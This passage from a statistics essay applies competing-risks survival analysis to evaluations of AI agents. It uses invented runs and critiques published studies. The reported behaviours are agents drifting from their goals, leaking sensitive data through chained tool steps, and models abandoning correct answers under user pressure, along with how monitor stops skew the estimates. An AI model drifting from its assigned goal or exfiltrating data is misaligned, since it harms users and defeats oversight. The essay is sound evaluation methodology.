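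The 77.5% total includes 35 percentage points of breakdowns, so calling it a drift rate is misleading. The total may still be what an operator wants if they have to step in whether the agent drifts or crashes.

### Would the broken-down runs have drifted?

With crashes included, the agent drifts in 42.5% of runs by step 50, which is the figure someone deploying it today needs. A developer about to fix the crashes needs to know how often it would drift without them, since every run the fix saves has more steps in which to drift. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) traces the study of competing risks to Bernoulli's attempt in 1760 to separate the risk of dying from smallpox from other causes of death.

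The usual model assigns each run two potential times, the step at which it would drift if it could not break down and the step at which it would break down if it could not drift. The log records only the earlier one. If the two times are independent, censoring runs when they break down gives correct estimates of drift in a world without breakdowns.

Logs of this kind cannot show whether the two times are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that for any pattern of first events, some model with independent times reproduces it exactly. Infinitely many models with dependent times also reproduce it, and they can imply very different answers to the question about prevention. More runs don't help, because the proof assumes that the pattern is known exactly. Since an independent model that fits the data always exists, a good fit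 is not evidence of independence, though Tsiatis notes that researchers often took satisfaction in one.

His example has two diseases, with potential times of death $Y_1$ and $Y_2$:

$$P(Y_1 > t_1,\, Y_2 > t_2) = \exp(-\lambda t_1 - \mu t_2 - \delta t_1 t_2).$$

If only the first disease existed, the chance of surviving past age $t$ would be $e^{-\lambda t}$. An analyst who assumes independence will estimate it as $e^{-\lambda t - \delta t^2/2}$, however much data they have. Tsiatis sets $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the true chance of surviving past age 10 is 37%. The analyst would get 13.5% with $\delta = 0.02$ and 0.25% with $\delta = 0.1$. In this model, animals that would survive one disease longest tend to die early of the other, so treating the deaths as independent overstates how deadly each disease is.

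For agents, the dependence may well be in the opposite direction, because a confusing task or a cluttered context could cause both crashes and drift. In that case the runs that crashed are the ones that would soon have drifted, and 62.5% is too low. But an agent could also keep rereading its instructions, stay on its goal and crash because its context overflows. If many of the breakdowns happened this way, 62.5% would be too high.

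### How far the answer can move

Without any assumption about dependence, the data still limit the answer. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that a run would drift by step $t$ if breakdowns were impossible. Lindqvist sets out the limits known as Peterson's bounds:

$$F_{\text{drift}}(t) \;\le\; G(t) \;\le\; F_{\text{drift}}(t) + F_{\text{break}}(t).$$

For the invented runs at step 50, the bounds on $G(t)$ are 42.5% and 77.5%. The lower bound is correct if none of the broken-down runs would have drifted by then, and the upper if all of them would have. The gap between $G(t)$ and the incidence of drift also never shrinks over time, because a broken-down run that would have drifted by one step would also have drifted by every later step. So if $G$ were at its upper bound of 70% at step 25, it would have to be 77.5% at step 50.

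A range of 35 points is too wide for most decisions. We can narrow it by assuming how the risk of drift in the crashed runs compares with the risk in the runs that continued. If the risks were equal, the four runs that crashed at step 5 would have had a 62.5% chance of drifting by step 50, which adds 12.5 points to the incidence of drift. The three that crashed at step 20 would have had a 50% chance, which adds 7.5 points. The total is 62.5%, the same as when crashes are treated as censoring. If the crashed runs' hazard of drift had been half that of the other runs, the total would be 54%, and if it had been double, 73%. A developer learns more from a range of 54% to 73%, reported with the assumption behind it, than from 62.5% alone.

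Independence is clearly a bad assumption for runs stopped by a monitor. Suppose that 60% of runs would drift within 50 steps, and that a monitor stops half of these just before they do. In the log, 30% of runs drift, 30% are stopped and 40% have neither event. Treating the stopped runs as censored gives an estimate of about 37%, well below the true 60%, which here equals the upper bound. Lindqvist describes the same problem in factories, where a maintenance crew repairs a machine because it shows signs of failing.

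An analyst who knows how the monitor works can solve the problem. If the monitor catches half of all departures regardless of when they occur, the analyst can double the 30%. Lindqvist discusses a similar assumption for maintenance crews, that their chance of catching a failure doesn't depend on when it would have happened. This assumption is much less plausible for crashes, because a run that would drift late has more steps in which to crash first.

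Another approach uses measured variables that differ between runs, such as task length or tool type. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which such variables get around Tsiatis's result, within two standard families of regression model. The answer then depends on the regression model being right, so the approach still requires an untestable assumption.

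### What preventing breakdowns would mean

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* ties these two questions to different interventions. If an evaluator assigns runs at random to one of two prompts and no run is cut short, the difference in the cumulative incidence of drift measures the total effect of changing the prompt. Randomisation is enough to establish this effect, without any assumption about breakdowns. But part of the effect may come from breakdowns. For example, a prompt that makes the agent crash at step 2 will lower the cumulative incidence of drift at step 50, though few people would consider that prompt better.

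The paper's direct effect leaves out whatever the prompt does to drift by way of breakdowns. It compares the two prompts in a world where breakdowns never happen, and estimating it takes three assumptions that randomising the prompt does not supply:

- Among runs with the same prompt and the same record so far, whether a run breaks down at the next step is unrelated to when it would otherwise have drifted.
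- Every kind of run that is still going has some chance of continuing without a breakdown.
- "Preventing breakdowns" refers to something definite enough that runs which never broke down show what would happen under it.

Under the first two assumptions, an analyst can weight the runs that continue to represent the ones that broke down, using the same kind of weights as for a token cap. The first assumption fails if something unrecorded, such as an ambiguity in the task, makes a run prone to both crashes and drift. If a study logs only the task and the model, the analyst has to assume that nothing that happened during a run affected both risks. Full transcripts would let the analyst account for early signs of confusion.

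The third assumption raises the strongest objection to the whole question. The paper describes the intervention as one that "somehow" eliminates the competing event, and treats this vagueness as a serious problem when the event is death from other causes. The vagueness matters for agents too. Suppose a run crashed because the agent deleted its own configuration file. A developer could make the file read-only, restore it automatically, or train the model not to delete files. Making the file read-only would leave the model unchanged but give it an error message to react to, while the training might change how the model treats its goal. These repairs could lead to different drift rates, so there is no single "drift rate without crashes" until someone specifies the repair.

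Some breakdowns may not be preventable in any useful sense. Beyersmann and colleagues cite work that distinguishes avoidable from unavoidable events. A crash caused by a missing file is avoidable, but when an agent's actions stop fitting any goal, it is much less clear what one would remove to get the same agent without the incoherence.

Unlike a doctor, an evaluator can often make the repair and observe what happens. They could restore each crashed run to the step before the crash, apply the fix and let it continue, or run the repaired agent 20 more times. They can then answer the developer's question for that repair from the cumulative incidence of drift in the new runs, without assuming anything about the runs that crashed.

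### Constant hazards and the largest safe budget

If the hazards are the same at every step, the sum for cumulative incidence has a closed form. Bouke derives it for agents that exceed their authorised scope, with completed tasks, safe stops and monitor stops as the competing endings. In terms of drift, let $e$ be the hazard of drift and $h$ the total hazard of all endings, budget stops excluded. The probability of drift within a budget of $K$ steps is

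$$F_{\text{drift}}(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} e\,(1-h)^{t-1} = \frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1-h)^K\right].$$

As the budget grows, this approaches $e/h$, the share of the total hazard that is due to drift.

The 20 invented runs contain 8 drifts and 7 breakdowns in 445 steps, so $e$ is 8/445, or 1.8%, and $h$ is 15/445, or 3.4%. The formula predicts that 43.7% of runs drift by step 50, close to the Aalen-Johansen estimate of 42.5%. With an unlimited budget, the prediction rises to 53%. The formula fits poorly at the start, where it predicts that 14% of runs drift by step 9, but none had.

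By the same formula, making an agent more reliable raises the share of its runs that drift. If the hazard of breakdown halves and the hazard of drift doesn't change, the share that drift by step 50 rises from 44% to 51%. With no breakdowns, it would be 60%.

That 60% again relies on independence. In an example that Lindqvist adapts from earlier work, both observed hazards are constant, and so is the hazard that would remain without the competing event. This last hazard must then be at least $e$ and less than $h$. Independence puts it at $e$, the most optimistic value possible. For the invented runs, values close to $h$ would bring drift by step 50 to nearly 82%. (This is above Peterson's upper bound of 77.5% because the constant-hazard formula overestimates the total number of events by step 50.)

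Bouke also solves the formula for the budget. If an operator will accept a probability of drift of at most $\varepsilon$, the largest budget is

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - \varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If $\varepsilon$ is $e/h$ or more, no budget is too large. For the invented runs and a tolerance of 10%, the formula allows six steps.

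Six steps seems too strict, given that no run drifted before step 10. Bouke says the limit assumes constant hazards and is not a guarantee. When hazards vary, he would use the last step at which the estimated incidence is within the tolerance, which here is step 9. But 20 runs can't establish that nine steps are safe. If the true chance of drifting by step 9 were 14%, 20 runs would show no drifts about 5% of the time. It takes 29 runs without a drift to rule out a 10% chance at the same level of confidence. If the agent knows its budget, hazards measured with a 50-step budget may not apply to a nine-step one.

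### A model that makes violation certain

In Bouke's formula, an agent with an impossible task is certain to exceed its scope eventually only if it never stops safely and no monitor stops it. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, reach a similar certainty for agents in general. They studied agents that leak data through a series of individually harmless steps, such as reading customer records, saving them to a file and emailing the file outside the company. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment, producing 357 runs that averaged 8.3 steps.

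The study records a violation when the agent has accessed sensitive data and used the network in a way that can't be undone. This event is related to goal drift but differs from it, since an agent that emails a sensitive file may be doing exactly what the user asked. The labels depend mostly on which tools and files the agent used, so an email counts as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive details first.

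They sort each step into one of five risk levels and estimate the chance of moving from one level to another.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is an absorbing Markov chain, in which the next level depends only on the current one and a run can never leave the "violated" state. Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that a run starting from any level reaches that state with probability 1, and conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised.

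The certainty follows from the choice of states, although they attribute it to the rule that an agent's accumulated exposure never falls. "Violated" is the only absorbing state, and a run can reach it from every other level, so the chain must end there even if the chance per step is one in a million. In their data, 186 of the 357 runs (52%) violated safety. The other 171 ended without a violation, and the chain has no state for that outcome.

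The model uses each run's moves between levels but does not record its completion. In effect, it censors completed runs and assumes that they would have continued with the same risk as the others. The certainty of a violation therefore applies to tasks that never end. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents stop when they finish their tasks, and recommend using the probability of a violation within the expected length of the task.

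A better solution is to give the other endings states of their own. Lindqvist (2022), in *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues*, uses Markov chains with one absorbing state for each competing risk. Suppose that a run at any level short of a violation has a fixed chance of ending before its next move, and otherwise follows the published table. (The chances here are invented, because the paper doesn't report endings by risk level.)

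| Chance of ending at each step | Runs from "safe" that ever reach a violation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 37% |

Once the chain includes the missing ending, a violation is no longer certain. If four out of five of these endings were completions and the rest breakdowns, the runs without a violation would split in the same proportion, and the chain would give a cumulative incidence for each.

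The recommended short-term probabilities have the same problem to a lesser degree. The published chain gives an agent at the mild level a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps. If each step also has a 10% chance of ending the run, this falls to about 35%. When runs average eight steps, many will end within the next five, so the correction matters. A monitor that stops agents when the uncorrected probability crosses a threshold would stop some of them too early.

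The paper's counts are more useful than its chain for estimating the share of whole tasks that end in a violation. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks violated safety, as did 80 of 100 on data handling, 4 of 90 on system administration and 2 of 67 on debugging. If few runs hit a step limit, these proportions are already cumulative incidences that account for the completions and breakdowns that occurred.

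## Comparing models and conditions with hazard regression

Dhodapkar and Pishori's counts differ so widely between kinds of task that the difference is clear without a statistical test, but most comparisons are closer. A developer may want to know whether a new prompt reduces drift when the runs also differ in model and task and end in several ways. Hazard regression estimates the effect of one difference between runs while holding the others fixed.

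Suppose the software repeated the goal to the agent at every step in ten of the 20 invented runs, but not in the other ten.

| Step | No reminders: runs at risk | What happens | Reminders: runs at risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Nothing | 10 | 4 breakdowns |
| 10 | 10 | 3 drifts | 6 | 1 drift |
| 20 | 7 | 1 breakdown | 5 | 2 breakdowns |
| 25 | 6 | 2 drifts | 3 | 1 drift |
| 30 | 4 | 1 token stop | 2 | 1 token stop |
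| 40 | 3 | 1 drift | 1 | Nothing |
| 50 | 2 | 2 step-limit stops | 1 | 1 step-limit stop |

The Aalen-Johansen estimate of drift by step 50 is 63% without reminders and 20% with them. But six of the ten runs with reminders broke down, compared with one of the runs without them. Because a run that has broken down can no longer drift, the difference between the estimates may overstate how well reminders prevent drift.

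### One row for every step

The regression needs one row for each of the 445 steps in the 20 runs. A run that breaks down at step 5 supplies five of them:

| Run | Step | Reminders | Tokens used before this step | Outcome at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 | None |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 1,100 | None |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 2,300 | None |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 3,600 | None |
| 1 | 5 | Yes | 5,000 | Breakdown |

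To study drift alone, code each row as 1 if the run drifts at that step and 0 otherwise, and fit a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 for a run with reminders and 0 for a run without. The step terms $\alpha_t$ let the hazard rise and fall during a run, and $e^{\beta}$ is the odds ratio, the factor by which reminders multiply the odds of drifting at each step.

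Splitting 20 runs into 445 rows, one per step, doesn't make the result more precise than 20 runs allow, because the rows give the same likelihood as the runs. For example, a run that drifts at step 10 has probability $(1-h(1))\cdots(1-h(9))\,h(10)$, which is exactly what its ten yes-or-no rows contribute to the likelihood in a logistic regression.

With a separate term for every step and no other variable, the model reproduces the simple fractions, such as 4/16 at step 10. At steps with no drifts, the estimated hazard is zero and $\alpha_t$ is infinitely negative. These steps provide no information about the effect of reminders, so only the 29 rows at steps 10, 25 and 40 affect the comparison. They give an odds ratio of 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 3.4, so the data are compatible with reminders cutting the odds of drift by about 90% or more than tripling them.

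An analyst can use fewer step terms. With one term for steps 1 to 25 (7 drifts in 345 rows) and one for steps 26 to 50 (1 drift in 100 rows), the odds ratio is 0.48. This coarser model assumes a constant hazard within each block. That assumption is risky when one condition's runs end early, because its rows then come mostly from the start of the block, and the odds ratio may include differences in hazard between earlier and later steps.

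### Drift and breakdown in one regression

A multinomial logistic regression handles both events together. It compares the probability of each event with the probability that neither happens:

$$\log\frac{h_{\text{drift}}(t)}{1-h(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta x, \qquad \log\frac{h_{\text{break}}(t)}{1-h(t)} = \gamma_t + \delta x.$$

Each event has its own step terms and its own coefficient for reminders. In the invented data, no step has both kinds of event, so the odds ratio for drift is still 0.54. The odds ratio for breakdown is 11.5, with an interval from 1.1 to 115. The evidence that reminders cause breakdowns is weak, but it is clearer than the evidence that they prevent drift.

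If we put the fitted drift hazards from runs without reminders and the fitted breakdown hazards from runs with reminders into the Aalen-Johansen sum, 32% of runs drift by step 50. The figure is 63% when both sets of hazards come from runs without reminders, and 20% when both come from runs with them. On this calculation, breakdowns account for 31 points of the 43-point difference, and a lower drift hazard accounts for the other 12. If we swap the drift hazards first, the shares are about 20 and 23 points. In either order, a large part of the apparent benefit of reminders comes from runs that broke down.

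### The Cox model and tied event times

Most software for survival analysis uses the regression model that David Cox published in 1972:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}.$$

The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ can have any shape, and $e^{\beta}$ is a hazard ratio. Cox's method estimates $\beta$ without estimating the baseline. For each drift, it calculates the probability that it was this run that drifted, given that one run in the risk set did. At step 40, the risk set holds three runs without reminders and one with, and one of the runs without reminders drifts. The probability that it was this run is $1/(3+e^{\beta})$, because $h_0(40)$ cancels. Multiplying these probabilities over all the drifts gives the partial likelihood, which the software maximises. As in the logistic model with a term for every step, steps without a drift don't affect the estimate of $\beta$.

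Cox designed the model for continuous time, where two events never coincide. Agent runs are measured in steps, so events often tie at the same step, and software packages handle ties differently. For the reminders, Breslow's approximation gives a hazard ratio of 0.63 and Efron's gives 0.61. The logistic model gives 0.54, but this is an odds ratio, which is further from 1 than the corresponding ratio of hazards when hazards are large. With hazards of 1% or 2% per step, all three estimates would be nearly equal. The logistic model has no problem with ties, and it seems the more natural choice because a step is a real unit of an agent's behaviour, not a rounded clock reading.

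Both models assume that a condition has the same proportional effect throughout a run, which in the Cox model is called the proportional-hazards assumption. If reminders halve the hazard at step 10, they must also halve it at step 40. An instruction that appears only at the start of a run could easily break this assumption if its influence fades as the context fills up. One check is to add the product of the condition and the step number to the regression and test whether its coefficient differs from zero. Another uses Schoenfeld residuals, which compare the covariates of the run that had the event with their average over the risk set at that step. A trend in these residuals over time indicates that the effect is changing.

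When the proportional-hazards assumption fails, the estimated hazard ratio is a kind of average over the steps at which events happened. It may not describe any particular step well, and separate ratios for early and late steps are more informative.

### Two agents with the same tendency to drift

Take two agents that each have a 1% hazard of drift at every step. One has a 1% hazard of breakdown, and the other has 5%. With a budget of 50 steps and the closed formula for constant hazards:

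| | Sturdy agent | Frail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of drift per step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hazard of breakdown per step | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Drifted by step 50 | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Broken down by step 50 | 31.8% | 79.6% |
| Neither | 36.4% | 4.5% |

The share of runs that drift by step 50 is half as large for the frail agent as for the sturdy one, although both are equally likely to drift at the next step if they are still running. The frail agent could even be more likely to drift at each step and still look safer. If its hazard of drift were 1.5% per step, 22.3% of its runs would drift by step 50, still well below the sturdy agent's 31.8%.

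With enough data, a regression for the cause-specific hazards would find a hazard ratio of 1 for drift and about 5 for breakdown. Those ratios describe the agents correctly, but an operator couldn't tell from the drift ratio alone that the sturdy agent will produce twice as many drifted runs. *A Proportional Hazards Model for the Subdistribution of a Competing Risk* (Fine and Gray, 1999) starts from the problem that a cause-specific hazard can't be directly interpreted as a probability of the event.

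### Fine and Gray's risk set

Their solution is a different hazard, the subdistribution hazard. For drift, it is the probability that a run drifts at step $t$ given that it has not drifted before, whether or not it has broken down:

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{F_{\text{drift}}(t) - F_{\text{drift}}(t-1)}{1 - F_{\text{drift}}(t-1)}.$$

Broken-down runs therefore stay in the risk set. It is strange to count a crashed run as at risk of drifting, but doing so makes the hazard correspond directly to the cumulative incidence, since

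$$1 - F_{\text{drift}}(t) = (1-\gamma(1))(1-\gamma(2))\cdots(1-\gamma(t)).$$

A crashed run shouldn't count fully forever, because the token cap might have censored it before step 40 if it had kept going. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* (Donoghoe and Gebski, 2017) sets out the usual weights. After a crash, a run counts in proportion to its estimated chance of having escaped censoring since then. Among the 20 invented runs, two of the six still going at step 30 hit the token cap, so that chance falls to 4/6.

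| Step | Event-free runs | Broken-down runs and their weight | Modified risk set | Drifts | Share not drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 4 × 1 | 20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 9 | 7 × 1 | 16 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 4 | 7 × 4/6 | 8.67 | 1 | 0.575 |

At step 40 the risk set holds four observed runs plus seven broken-down runs worth 4.67, or 8.67 in total. One of these drifts, so the share that has not drifted falls from 0.65 to $0.65 \times (1 - 1/8.67) = 0.575$. The incidence of drift is 42.5%, the same as the Aalen-Johansen estimate. (Readers who look up Donoghoe and Gebski should note that their printed Aalen-Johansen formula has $1-\hat S$ where it needs $\hat S$.)

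The weights are simpler when the evaluator knows when each run would have been censored. If a step limit of 50 were the only limit, every crashed run would have a weight of one until step 50 and zero afterwards. With a token cap, nobody knows at which step a crashed run would have run out of tokens, so the evaluator must estimate the weights, either from all runs together or separately for each condition. In simulated studies of 300 patients, Donoghoe and Gebski found that this choice had little effect on bias but changed the mean squared error by up to about 5%. The choice could matter more for agents if one model writes far more than another and so reaches the cap much earlier.

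Fine and Gray's regression assumes that a condition multiplies the subdistribution hazard by a constant. For reminders, that constant is about 0.30. It is much further from 1 than the cause-specific hazard ratios of 0.5 to 0.6 because it includes the effect of the breakdowns.

The assumption of a constant subdistribution hazard ratio is often false when the cause-specific hazards are proportional. For the two agents, the subdistribution hazards are equal at step 1, since neither agent has crashed yet. By step 25 the frail agent's hazard is about a third of the sturdy agent's, and by step 50 about a tenth, because most of the frail agent's risk set consists of crashed runs. A constant ratio of 0.45 would match the two incidences at step 50, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed property of the agents.

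The choice of regression depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a prompt makes a working agent more likely to leave its goal needs the cause-specific hazard of drift. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* gives the same advice for causal questions, recommending that a study of how obesity affects death from heart disease use a Cox model that treats deaths from other causes as censored. An operator who must plan for the number of runs that will drift needs the cumulative incidence, which Fine and Gray's model describes directly. If prediction is the only aim, a more flexible method may do better. On ten datasets with competing risks, Alberge and colleagues found that neural networks trained directly on cumulative incidence predicted better than the same networks trained through hazards.

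In either case, a report should give results for both drift and breakdown, because the drift results from Fine and Gray's model can't show whether an agent drifts less often because it is more faithful or because it crashes more. The cause-specific hazards of drift and breakdown together can show this, so if there is room for only one regression, the multinomial model, which estimates both, is the better choice.

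### Tests for two groups

An evaluator comparing two conditions, with no other variables, can use the log-rank test instead of a regression. The test compares the number of events in one group with the number expected if both groups had the same hazard. At step 10, four of the 16 runs at risk drift. Ten of the 16 have no reminders, so the expected number of drifts in that group is $4 \times 10/16 = 2.5$. Adding the expected drifts at steps 25 and 40 gives 5.25, compared with six observed. A difference this small could easily arise by chance ($p$ about 0.5).

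A second log-rank test, for breakdowns, gives a clearer result. Six of the seven breakdowns happened in runs with reminders, where we would expect 3.25 if the hazards were equal ($p$ about 0.02). Each test treats the other kind of event as censoring, which is valid when only hazards are compared.

Gray's test (1988) compares the cumulative incidences using the modified risk sets, in which crashed runs remain. The expected number of drifts without reminders is then only 3.8, because the crashed runs with reminders still count as at risk. The excess is 2.2 drifts instead of 0.75, and $p$ is roughly 0.1 if we borrow the log-rank variance formula. Donoghoe and Gebski explain that Gray's test is identical to a score test from Fine and Gray's model when the analyst estimates the censoring weights separately in each group.

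The log-rank test can miss a difference in drift rates that changes direction during the run. If one agent drifts mostly before step 10 and another mostly after step 40, the first agent's higher rate early on and lower rate later can cancel out in the test statistic. Plotting the survival curves before testing guards against this, as does fitting separate effects for early and late steps.

### Runs that share a task

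Evaluators usually run an agent several times on each task, and runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. For example, the agent may drift in nine out of ten runs on an ambiguous task but in none on a clear one. Because of this similarity, standard errors that treat all the runs as independent are too small.

A common rule of thumb shows the size of the problem. If each task has $m$ runs and the correlation between two runs on the same task is $\rho$, the variance grows by the factor

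$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 tasks, ten runs per task and a within-task correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times what it would be if all the runs were independent. The 200 runs carry as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the correct standard errors are nearly twice those that ignore the correlation. A comparison of two prompts on the same tasks is less affected, because a hard task is hard under both prompts, but the effect of a prompt can differ between tasks.

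Cluster-robust standard errors allow for dependence among rows from the same task. In a logistic regression, each row pulls the estimate up or down. The usual formula treats these pulls as independent, while the robust formula adds them up within each task and measures how much the totals vary between tasks. With few tasks, the robust errors are unreliable and usually too small, so adding tasks helps more than adding runs per task. Resampling whole tasks has the same limitation.

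The cluster should be the largest unit that runs share. Li and colleagues cluster by conversation, which accounts for repeated turns within a conversation. But they put the same 700 questions to nine models, so each question appears in up to nine conversations, and clustering by question would be safer.

### Personas in the marshmallow experiments

The largest hazard regression on agents that bears on goal drift comes from Bogdanov and colleagues. Their 84,540 runs cover eight models, most of them small or now old, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The event is an early claim of the smaller reward, and the experimenters varied four things:

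- whether agents could see the choices of others
- an age persona: child, adult, senior or none
- an appetite: craving, liking, neutral or none
- whether the agent had to question itself with a special tool before answering, or merely could

This makes 64 combinations for each model. The regression is the logistic one above, with a term for each step and terms for the four factors and the model.

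| Comparison | Odds ratio for claiming at a given step |
|---|---|
| Child persona, compared with adult | 8.65 |
| Senior persona, compared with adult | 5.60 |
| No age persona, compared with adult | 0.90 |
| Neutral appetite, compared with craving | 0.26 |
| Required self-questioning, compared with optional | 1.10 |
| Isolated, compared with seeing others' choices | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 8.65 raises a hazard of 1% to 8%, but a hazard of 10% only to 49%, so it doesn't mean that an agent is 8.65 times as likely to claim. The effect is still very large, but it is less clear that it measures drift. The rules in the prompt allow an agent to claim at any time, so an agent that plays a child craving sweets and eats the marshmallow may be following its persona's instructions. Bogdanov and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect objectives that the prompt induced.

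They also sort the models into three hazard patterns. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 have a spike in the first few steps. Llama 3.1-8B and Devstral-Small have an early spike and a second rise from about step 14. They seem to have sorted the models by eye, and the groupings are inconsistent. Qwen3-235B is listed as near-flat in one place and early-spike in another, and one table puts DeepSeek 3.1 in a fourth group.

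The regression gives all eight language models the same step terms, so their curves can differ in height but not in shape. It therefore doesn't test these patterns, and if they are real, the assumption of a shared shape is wrong. The persona effect probably isn't constant either, because the early spike grows under the child and craving personas and shrinks when the experimenters remove personas. The figure of 8.65 is therefore an average over steps and language models. A regression with separate step terms for each language model and persona effects that change over time would be more informative.

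*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, a companion study that used only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, shows how much averaging across models can hide. The odds ratio for the child persona was 66.3. Isolation reduced the odds of claiming to 0.78 times their level when agents could see others (95% interval 0.73 to 0.83), whereas the same comparison across the eight models shows almost no difference. The companion study used cluster-robust standard errors. Bogdanov and colleagues don't mention any, although agents that watch each other are not independent. This dependence hardly matters for the persona results, but it could matter for an odds ratio as close to 1 as 1.10.

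These experiments barely test the treatment of competing events. Only 15 of the 84,540 runs were invalid, because the agent could answer with just two fixed sentences and had nothing to crash. Even if all 15 were breakdowns, they could change the overall share of claims by no more than 0.02 percentage points. An agent that edits files for hours will not be so tidy. (The published claim rate of 17.6% is also slightly higher than the 14,025 claims imply, which is 16.6% of runs. It seems to be an average over experimental cells of unequal size.)

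### Covariates that change during a run

The run-step table can include variables that change between rows, such as tokens used, errors so far or the number of peers that have given up. In each row, these variables must use only information known before that step's outcome. A variable that uses later information can predict drift extremely well simply because it reflects the outcome.

Even when a variable is timed correctly, the group of runs it describes changes over time. Bogdanov and colleagues plot the average share of peers that waiting agents have seen claim the reward. This average sometimes falls, although one would expect it only to rise. It falls because agents that have seen many peers claim are more likely to claim too, and then leave the risk set.

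Li and colleagues built their study of chatbots around such variables. They asked models questions in 39 subjects, kept only the conversations in which the first answer was right, and then applied up to eight rounds of pressure, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a false claim of expertise. The event is the first wrong answer, and the data cover 36,951 turns from nine models. Their "semantic drift" refers to changes in the user's messages, not to an agent leaving its goal. They converted each message into a vector and measured its distance from the previous one. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances up to the current turn.

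In the paper's Cox model, a large jump from one message to the next raises the hazard of a wrong answer, with hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift has hazard ratios between 0.2 and 0.8, so the paper calls it protective and suggests that models adapt. The abstract of the latest version, from February 2026, still calls it protective. Yet the paper also labels the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift "high-risk", with a median of 4.2 turns before the first error, compared with more than 7.8 in the low-risk group.

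The second statement is probably a labelling mistake. The paper gives medians for six statistical models, and the high-risk median varies from 4.1 to 4.6 turns. If cumulative drift alone had defined the groups, all six high-risk groups would contain the same conversations and have the same median. The groups more likely come from each model's own predictions, in which case we can't use these medians to judge cumulative drift by itself.

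The protective effect needs a closer look because cumulative drift can grow only while a conversation lasts. Suppose that every conversation has a 20% chance of failing at each turn, and that every message after the first adds 0.5 to its cumulative drift but drift has no effect on the model. A conversation must then reach turn 5 to collect a total of 2, and 41% of those that reach it get through all eight turns without failing. None of the conversations with smaller final totals do, because they all failed before turn 5. An analyst who compared final totals would wrongly conclude that drift protects models.

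Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Shin, Kim and colleagues define it in *Immortal Time Bias Prevalence and Influence on Estimates in Systematic Reviews* as an error caused by misclassifying or excluding intervals of time. For example, patients must survive a year to complete a year-long treatment, so completing it will seem to improve survival even if it has no effect.

The equations for the Cox model avoid this problem because they use only the drift accumulated up to the current turn and compare conversations at the same turn. In the example, every conversation has the same total at turn 5, so a correctly fitted model would find no effect. The accelerated failure time models in the same paper, which describe how a variable stretches or shortens the time to failure, are more vulnerable because they use one summary of drift per conversation. If that summary includes the final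 total, the models predict a conversation's length from a quantity that depends on that length.

Even with correct timing, the Cox result could have other explanations. Conversations that get through several sharp shifts may simply involve questions that the model knows well, in which case past drift would be a sign of robustness rather than its cause. The basic Cox model includes a frailty term to allow for such unobserved differences, but the version that produced the ratios of 0.2 to 0.8 does not. The messages also come from eight fixed templates, so differences in cumulative drift at any given turn must depend heavily on which templates a conversation has already used. Conversations with high cumulative drift may already have been through the harshest ones. Li and colleagues mention this kind of fading pressure as a possibility. This evidence doesn't show that cumulative drift protects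 a model or that it marks high risk.

A landmark analysis would be a better test. It takes the conversations that are still correct after turn 4, compares their drift up to that turn, and counts errors only from turn 5 onward. Randomising the order of the messages would also separate the effect of a shift's size from the effect of the kind of pressure. Analyses that relate goal drift to tokens used or tool calls made need the same precautions, because a run that drifts at step 3 has used few tokens and made few tool calls by then.

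The paper's case against the Cox model is also weaker than it looks. Its tests find that the effect of message-to-message jumps changes over time ($p$ of 0.032 and 0.021 in the two versions of the model). Li and colleagues conclude from this that the risk of failure accelerates during a conversation, but the tests don't show that, because a Cox model allows a baseline hazard of any shape. They recommend accelerated failure time models instead, and the best calibrated of these is a Weibull model. When covariates are fixed for each conversation, a Weibull model also assumes proportional hazards, so its advantage over the Cox model can't come from dropping that assumption.

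The Cox models' scores suggest a mistake in converting hazards to probabilities, which is easy to make when covariates change every turn. On the Brier score, which averages the squared error of predicted probabilities, the Cox models get 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every conversation. The best Weibull model gets 0.175. Yet the Cox models rank conversations by risk about as well as the others, with a concordance index of 0.86 to 0.87. As Alberge and colleagues point out, that index ignores the size of the predicted risks, so a conversion mistake could worsen the Brier score while leaving the ranking intact.

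## Restricted mean time to drift

A hazard ratio shows how strongly a condition affects the risk of drift, but an operator scheduling checks needs a figure in steps, such as the mean or median time to drift. When some runs are censored and others break down, it may not be possible to estimate either one from the data.

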